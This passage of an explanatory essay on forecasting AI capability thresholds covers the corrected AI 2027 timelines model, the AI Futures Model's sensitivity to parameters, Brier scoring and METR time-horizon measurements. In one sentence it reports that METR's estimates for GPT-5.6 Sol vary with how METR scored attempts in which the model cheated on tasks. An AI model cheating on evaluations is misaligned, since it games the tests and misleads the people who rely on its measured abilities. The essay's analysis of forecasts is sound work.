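### Fit to the past

The last main objection was that the model did not fit past data. titotal ran it backward from 2025 and found that it put the AI speed-up of software research at about 0.6 in 2022. A value of 1 means no effect, so 0.6 would mean that AI was slowing research down. The superexponential curve, combined with the research speed-up, also fit METR's past measurements badly.

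Both problems came largely from a bug. Suppose the speed-up is 1.1 now and will be 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. Lifland meant the amount above 1 to grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5, which makes the halfway speed-up √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1 = 1.87. The code applied exponential growth to the whole speed-up, which made the halfway value √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. The model attributes the other half of progress to computing power, which AI doesn't speed up, so overall progress at the halfway point was 2.03 times the 2024 pace instead of 1.43 times. Lifland and Jurkovic now say the bug made the median about nine months too early.

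With the bug fixed, the speed-up never drops below 1, and the superexponential curve fits METR's past data much better. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute the better fit partly to luck, since they hadn't compared the model with past data before publishing it. The exponential curve fits the three oldest points worse than before.

Even a good fit wouldn't have settled which curve to use. titotal fitted two upward-bending curves to METR's data, each with three parameters, and could hardly tell them apart. One gives an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gives a horizon of a few months.

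titotal found that the second model's simulation did not use the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. It used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves, which Lifland describes as informed by the curve. The curve depended on a guess that scores would level off at about 2.0, above the target of 1.5, but an unconstrained fit suggested that they had already almost levelled off. The write-up did include the forecasters' ranges, and titotal withdrew a claim that it didn't, but a reader could easily have thought that the dates came from the data. The Project has since abandoned the RE-Bench step.

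The corrections that titotal and Johnson prompted, plus a few small ones of the Project's own, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo conclude that 2027 remained a serious possibility, while titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. A 30% chance is still large enough to affect some decisions, but the drop of about 25 points shows how much the original figure depended on errors that no input range covered.

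### The AI Futures Model

The Project replaced both models in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. It has three stages, each ending at a higher threshold:

1. AI automates coding, ending with the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff.
2. AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches the best human's.
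3. AI researchers improve their successors until AI far exceeds the best people at nearly all mental work, which the Project calls artificial superintelligence.

The model uses time horizons in a more limited way than the AI 2027 forecast did. It first converts METR's trend over time into a relationship between horizon and effective compute. It extends this relationship to the horizon an Automated Coder needs, to estimate the effective compute required. It then draws a curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do, with the curve matching today's estimated speed-up and reaching 100% at that level of effective compute.

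From there the model simulates research. Human and AI coders prepare experiments, which need computing power, and research taste determines how much is learned from each one. The results improve software efficiency, which raises effective compute and so automates more coding. Software also gets harder to improve as it advances. In the Monte Carlo version, the program repeats the whole simulation with newly drawn parameters.

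At median settings, Lifland and his colleagues forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the April 2025 model with superexponential growth. They attribute about two years of the delay to a smaller boost from AI doing research. New parameter estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about a year.

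### The parameter that moves the date by 21 years

Changing one parameter, which Kwa calls the "doubling difficulty growth factor" in his note for METR, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It is the effective compute needed for each doubling of the horizon, divided by the amount needed for the previous doubling. If effective compute grows steadily, a value of 1 means the horizon grows exponentially, and a value below 1 means it grows superexponentially. Lifland's median is 0.92.

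A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the 80% horizon is 30 minutes, the next doubling takes 5.5 months (Lifland's median in December 2025), and effective compute grows steadily. The horizon needed is either 3 years (Kokotajlo's estimate at the time) or 125 years (Lifland's median).

| Growth factor | Months to a 3-year horizon | Months to a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 33 | 35 |
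| 0.92 | 47 | 55 |
| 1 | 75 | 104 |
| 1.05 | 103 | 167 |

The choice between a 3-year and a 125-year threshold changes the forecast by only 8 months with a growth factor of 0.92, but by about two and a half years with exponential growth. The growth factor and the threshold therefore interact strongly, so a one-at-a-time test with the factor fixed at 0.92 would make the threshold look unimportant.

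In the full model, computing power grows more slowly in future decades, which delays a late crossing further. Kokotajlo found that assuming plain exponential growth, with his other settings unchanged, delayed his forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Also assuming the faster doubling time of about 4 months seen in recent models moved the forecast to 2030.

After Kwa noticed that the growth factor also seemed to affect the later stages, one of the model's developers tried two changes separately. Raising the factor to 0.99 moved the forecast for the Automated Coder to January 2040, and lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months moved it to December 2039. Superintelligence followed about four years and two months later in both cases, so the growth factor seems to affect the later stages mainly by changing when they begin. When they begin later, computing power grows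 more slowly.

The developers' published sensitivity analysis, which they call basic, finds that a few parameters matter much more than the rest, and the model's website has sliders for the five most influential. Kwa's summary of the model lists the growth factor, the current doubling time and the required horizon as the main influences on the date of the Automated Coder. The time from there to superintelligence depends most on how fast AI's research taste improves. Another large uncertainty is how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201 times.

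### Correlation between the stages

The Monte Carlo version correlates the parameters that control progress in coding with those that control progress in research taste. Some parameters also affect both stages directly. As a result, draws with early coding automation tend to have a faster intelligence explosion.

The developers measured this with the ratio of successive doubling times for AI's boost to research, counting only improvements in research taste. The AI 2027 forecast put the equivalent ratio at about 0.7, so each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model, 17% of all draws are at least that fast, compared with 35% of the draws that reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

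Kokotajlo isn't sure this correlation has the right sign. If AI takes longer to automate research, companies will have far more computing power by then, which could make the explosion faster. The chance of an explosion that is both early and rapid depends on this judgement.

### From the model's median to the forecasters' own

Neither Lifland nor Kokotajlo treats the model's output as a final answer. In December 2025 the model with Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for full coding automation and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved these to mid-2032 and 2085, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and for a possible shortage of training data, which the model leaves out. In April 2025 he had made a similar correction, from December 2028 to 2030, and later thought it had been wise.

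Kokotajlo added a year to the model's dates, giving 2030 for the Automated Coder and 2031 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. He also widened the distribution in both directions, though he was unsure whether the corrections should make his dates earlier or later.

These adjustments let the forecasters include structural uncertainty that the simulation can't represent. Their size comes entirely from judgement, but the forecasters report the model's result separately, so readers can see how much they added.

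The Project's forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon that an Automated Coder needs, which is one of the most influential inputs. He later gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, which put his median roughly two years earlier than in December.

### More inputs or fewer?

Kwa built his eight-parameter model partly to avoid the growth factor. He accepts that complex models can be more accurate, but argues in the METR note that they can also be more sensitive to their assumptions, more prone to overfitting and harder to understand. titotal also raises the overfitting problem, pointing out that METR's trend had 11 data points when the AI 2027 forecast came out, while the full time-horizon calculation had about nine parameters. Most of the extra parameters in such models therefore come from judgement.

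Many small judgements can also combine into a large bias. If ten inputs multiply together and each shortens the predicted time by 10%, the prediction is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the true time, even though each estimate would look reasonable alone. The errors would partly cancel if they were independent, but not if they came from a shared outlook.

Lifland defends detailed models on the grounds that forecasters still have to account for any factor the model omits, usually through an intuitive adjustment that nobody can inspect. Omitting a real influence can therefore hide a judgement as effectively as adding a poorly chosen parameter. The history of the AI 2027 forecast supports Lifland's argument. Its April version handled diminishing returns to research so crudely that correcting this moved the median by 13 months.

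A simple model can also give a more confident forecast than its author would. Lifland told Kwa that his model seemed implausibly confident of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his own overall view was less certain. His model assumes a single path for computing power and staff, and a single shape for the automation curve. A commenter on Kwa's note allowed for more bottlenecks in research and found a delay of perhaps two years. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of computing power had much larger effects.

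In his stronger argument, Kwa doubts that anyone can say what a three-year horizon means in practice, and he would rather measure directly how much AI speeds up research. As an illustration, he supposed that AI had automated at most 20% of research work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later. If that growth continued, automation would be nearly complete before about 2045 even with a growth factor of 1, so the 2049 date would be too late.

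Both percentages were guesses, and the second was based on a figure on the Project's website that Lifland then corrected. Lifland doubted that such measurements would give much narrower ranges than time horizons do, but the two agreed that the measurements might do so by the end of 2026. Being able to measure the two or three influential parameters matters more here than how many parameters there are.

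Kwa's simple model puts 99% automation in 2032, close to Lifland's adjusted date for full coding automation. Kwa takes this as a sign that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust. The agreement is weak support, because he based his parameter ranges partly on other timelines models and the two thresholds differ.

Outsiders can check a small program more easily than a large one. The speed-up bug was in the published AI 2027 code from the start, and exposing its effects took an unpaid reader two months and a long critique. Kwa, who works on AI forecasting professionally, wrote that he couldn't find the new model's equations in one place and needed about an hour with its developers to understand it.

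## How have threshold forecasts fared, and how can they be tested?

Reading a model's code can reveal mistakes like the speed-up bug, but the only direct test of a forecast's probabilities is to compare them with what happens. Few forecasts of AI thresholds have reached their dates yet, and Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses.

### Scoring a probability

A testable forecast needs a measurable threshold, a date and a probability. Many prominent warnings lack at least one of these. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, who sees "a reasonable chance" that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months. "Reasonable" could mean 5% or 40%, so it's unclear what outcome would count against his forecast.

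A single numerical forecast isn't enough to judge a forecaster. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will cross a threshold and it doesn't, the forecaster may have been wrong or just unlucky. With many forecasts, we can check calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, grades a set of forecasts with one number:

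Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose three forecasters answer the same ten questions, each about a different threshold, and AI crosses two of the thresholds in time.

| Probabilities given | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for all ten | (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.95²) / 10 | 0.183 |
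| 20% for all ten | (8 × 0.20² + 2 × 0.80²) / 10 | 0.160 |
| 80% for the two crossings, 10% for the rest | (8 × 0.10² + 2 × 0.20²) / 10 | 0.016 |

The forecaster who said 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but scores worse than the one who had some idea which thresholds AI would cross.

Forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Nguyen and Fithian used several proper rules to compare ways of estimating time horizons.

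It takes at least about twenty independent questions to tell whether a forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time or only 50% of the time. No one has nearly that many resolved forecasts about AI thresholds.

### A forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast what the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. The long-run trend would have taken that to a little under 20 hours. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up, and put her 20th percentile at about 15 hours and her 80th at about 40.

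Weeks later METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its uncertainty interval was so wide. But Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours, and AI agents had written programs such as a web browser that would take a person weeks or months.

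She also argued that very long tasks are mostly bundles of shorter ones. If so, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on a project of any size by splitting it among copies of itself, and time horizons would start to grow faster than exponentially.

If her original range was roughly lognormal, it gave about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours. Extrapolating the 131-day doubling time since 2023 gives 40 hours, her 80th percentile, and the 89-day doubling time since 2024 gives about 110 hours. METR published both doubling times two weeks after her forecast. If either trend continued, the horizon would be near the edge of her range or far outside it.

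The January forecast may still turn out better than the revision. Several estimates have appeared since February:

| AI | Estimated 50% horizon | Place in the January forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring) | At least 16 hours | Above the 20th percentile |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | Anywhere |
| Best available models (November) | 30 to 40 hours | Between the median and the 80th percentile |
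| GPT-6 Astra on METR's new suite | About a work week | Near the 80th percentile |

METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ according to how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The November estimate comes from Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, who inferred horizons from Anthropic's index of benchmark results. The post *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces his chart. His figure is presumably for 50% success, since the post's own comparison implies only about 9 hours at 80%.

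Suppose the best horizon in December is 35 hours. Cotra's percentiles give an 80% chance of exceeding 15 hours, a 50% chance of exceeding 24 and a 20% chance of exceeding 40. These forecasts score 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04, an average of 0.11. If the horizon is 110 hours, the average is 0.31. Her February guess came without a probability, so it can't be scored.

She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, she scores 0.01 and someone who had said 1% would score 0.0001, but one such question can't show which of them was right.

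### The 2025 date for month-long tasks

In its 2025 paper, METR extrapolated a 207-day doubling time to forecast a one-month horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% interval starting in mid-2028. Nobody has announced a crossing yet, but progress is already ahead of that trend. Working back from mid-2029, the trend implies a horizon of about 2.6 hours in February 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, and the bottom of its 95% interval, 5 hours, is about twice the trend's value.

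Progress would now have to slow sharply for the crossing to fall inside the 80% interval. If the best horizon was 35 hours in November 2026, any doubling time shorter than about 260 days puts the one-month horizon before mid-2028, when the interval begins. A doubling time of 260 days is twice the 129 days that Malo and colleagues found for models since 2023. A crossing before mid-2028 would make the 80% interval wrong, but a forecaster who had said only "90% by mid-2030" would still look right, because the crossing would have happened by then.

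The error came partly from the trend and partly from the measurements. Fitting only models since 2023 shortened the doubling time from 207 days to 165, and METR's enlarged suite shortened it again to 131, so each accounts for roughly half of the change. METR reports that the new horizons of individual models mostly lie within their old intervals, but these small errors together still changed the slope of the fitted trend.

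Errors in the human task times probably had little to do with it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time, but testing this requires data METR hasn't released.

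The 80% interval did not allow for any change of pace. The rough allowance made earlier moved the interval's early end to the end of 2027, still slightly later than the September 2027 crossing that Malo and colleagues project.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards an AI for successful answers. A time horizon of 5 hours in late 2025 would grow to 54 hours a year later at the post's fast pace of one doubling every 3.5 months, and to 16 hours at the old pace of one every 7 months. Todd's 30 to 40 hours is in between, which is consistent with a partial slowdown or with a fast pace that was always a little slower than one doubling every 3.5 months.

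### Misses in both directions

Other forecasts have also been too slow. Think Fast, a test suite, measures the time horizon of AIs that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Its researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is probably already at 15 to 40 minutes.

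Their measurement is shaky because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and they could only get an estimate by adding longer, artificial tasks. But even the low end of their range for Astra, 8 minutes, is above their forecast for 2028.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In November METR reported on its 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so AI alone sped up progress by a factor of roughly 1.7.

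This is weaker evidence of a miss than it looks. METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3, and Greenblatt's range ends at 1.3. METR also warns that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't examine the estimate closely.

The AI 2027 scenario, by contrast, was too fast, at least on time horizons. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, it had AIs doing tasks that take people months by late 2026, far above Todd's figure of 30 to 40 hours. Yet thezvi puts the research speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the same scenario. A forecast can be too fast on one measure and too slow on another, which is one reason to decide in advance which measure counts.

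### Many forecasts, one trend

Three forecasts that missed on the slow side may be weak evidence of a systematic bias, because they were about the same companies over the same two years and all depended on how fast AI would improve after 2024. A calibrated forecaster's 80% interval has a 10% chance of missing early, so three independent early misses would have a chance of 1 in 1,000. If one surprise about the pace of improvement caused all three misses, their joint chance could be close to 1 in 10.

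If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, then n forecasts carry about as much information about calibration as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten forecasts with a correlation of r = 0.5 provide less information than two independent ones. Adding another ten about the same trend barely helps, since the equivalent number of independent forecasts cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

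The record also has a selection problem. Cotra wrote about her forecast because she thought it had gone wrong, and people are less likely to write about a forecast that is on track. A fair record would have to include every forecast a person made, registered before the results came in.

Testing a model on past data that wasn't used to fit it, as Epoch AI did for its eight curves, gives more test cases. But those cases come from one history, so they can't show how well the model would forecast if the trend broke differently in the future.

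### When the tasks run out

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged task suite as nearly saturated. When METR later tested Claude Mythos Preview, it could estimate the model's time horizon only as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

Statisticians call a result like "at least 16 hours" a censored observation, meaning that the true value is known only to lie above some limit. A forecaster should weight each possible trend by the probability of a result of 16 hours or more under that trend, rather than discard the result or treat it as exactly 16.

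Suppose a forecaster has four candidate trends that predict horizons of 6, 12, 24 and 100 hours for a new model. Each trend starts with a weight of 25%, and models scatter around the trend by 0.6 doublings, as in the invented case.

| Horizon the trend predicts | Chance of 16 hours or more | New weight, using "at least 16" | New weight, using "exactly 16" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1% | 0.4% | 4% |
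| 12 hours | 24% | 12% | 53% |
| 24 hours | 84% | 40% | 42% |
| 100 hours | Nearly 100% | 48% | Under 0.01% |

The bound nearly rules out the slowest trend but provides little evidence on whether the true value is closer to 24 or 100 hours. Treating it as an exact measurement would wrongly eliminate the fastest trend and favour a slow one. The bound for Mythos Preview is also uncertain, since METR's interval extends down to 8.5 hours. A forecaster with the raw data can avoid relying on the bound by fitting the trend directly to the passes and failures on each task.

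Censoring also limits what we can learn about crossing dates. Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours in February and Mythos Preview at at least 16 after its release in April, so if both measurements are right, AI crossed 16 hours between those releases. But the old suite couldn't determine whether AI crossed the invented case's 160-hour threshold by the end of 2026, so that outcome would be "unknown". Scoring it as "no" would unfairly reward forecasters who expected slow progress.

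METR can miss a crossing even below the ceiling because it doesn't test every model. Its tracker listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Companies also have unreleased models that are stronger than the public ones. A forecast should therefore specify whether unreleased models count, which version of the suite applies, and what happens if METR replaces it. METR replaced the suite in November, so Cotra's question may never have an official answer in its original terms.

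Some of the tests in the November suite don't produce a time horizon. In one, AIs designed evaluations for METR's staff to judge, and Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. A forecaster could ask when the staff will first find one useful, though the answer would depend on who is judging.

Thresholds can also be based on companies' records of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, AI agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A question such as "Will agents complete half of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks by June 2027?" has a date and no ceiling problem. But OpenAI itself measures the outcome, and the result depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only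 25% of those that involved writing certain kinds of code, so giving them more monitoring work would raise the average without any improvement in AI.

### Choosing the date to ask about

How long a precaution takes to build determines which part of the distribution matters. In the three-input case, the median time to crossing is 16 months, and a company needs 9 months to prepare. Suppose it reviews its plans every 3 months and must decide whether to start now or wait for the next review.

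If the company starts preparing now, it will be ready unless AI crosses the threshold within 9 months, which has a 13% chance. If it waits 3 months, it will be unprepared for any crossing within 12 months, which has a 29% chance. Waiting therefore adds 16 percentage points to the chance of being unprepared. If being unprepared would cost 20 times as much as starting 3 months early, the company should start now whenever waiting adds more than 5 points.

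Starting now won't help in the 13% of cases in which AI crosses the threshold within 9 months. In those cases, the company needs a cruder precaution that it can finish sooner, such as restricting who can use the model, and neither this decision nor the decision to start now depends on the median.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers also set triggers, observable events that make them reconsider their plans. One of their examples is an AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. In the invented case, a trigger at two weeks of work, or 80 hours, is only one doubling below the 160-hour threshold, so it gives 4 months' warning at a 4-month doubling time. A company that needs 9 months would have to set its trigger at about 34 hours. To get 9 months' warning even at a doubling time of 2.7 months, the 10th percentile in the three-input case, it would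 have to set the trigger at 16 hours.

A precaution also has to make sense if AI doesn't cross the threshold early. Mother Jones reports that even among people who fear AI takeover, the consensus is that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks a superintelligence that can automate AI research is less likely than not to arrive in 2027. He argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that or has no fallback if progress takes longer.

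Preparation can change the outcome. If companies slow down because a forecast alarmed them, AI crosses the threshold later and the forecast looks wrong. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking conditional questions, such as how the crossing date would change under different policies. A forecaster could give one probability assuming no deliberate slowdown and another assuming a six-month pause, then score only the one whose condition came true.
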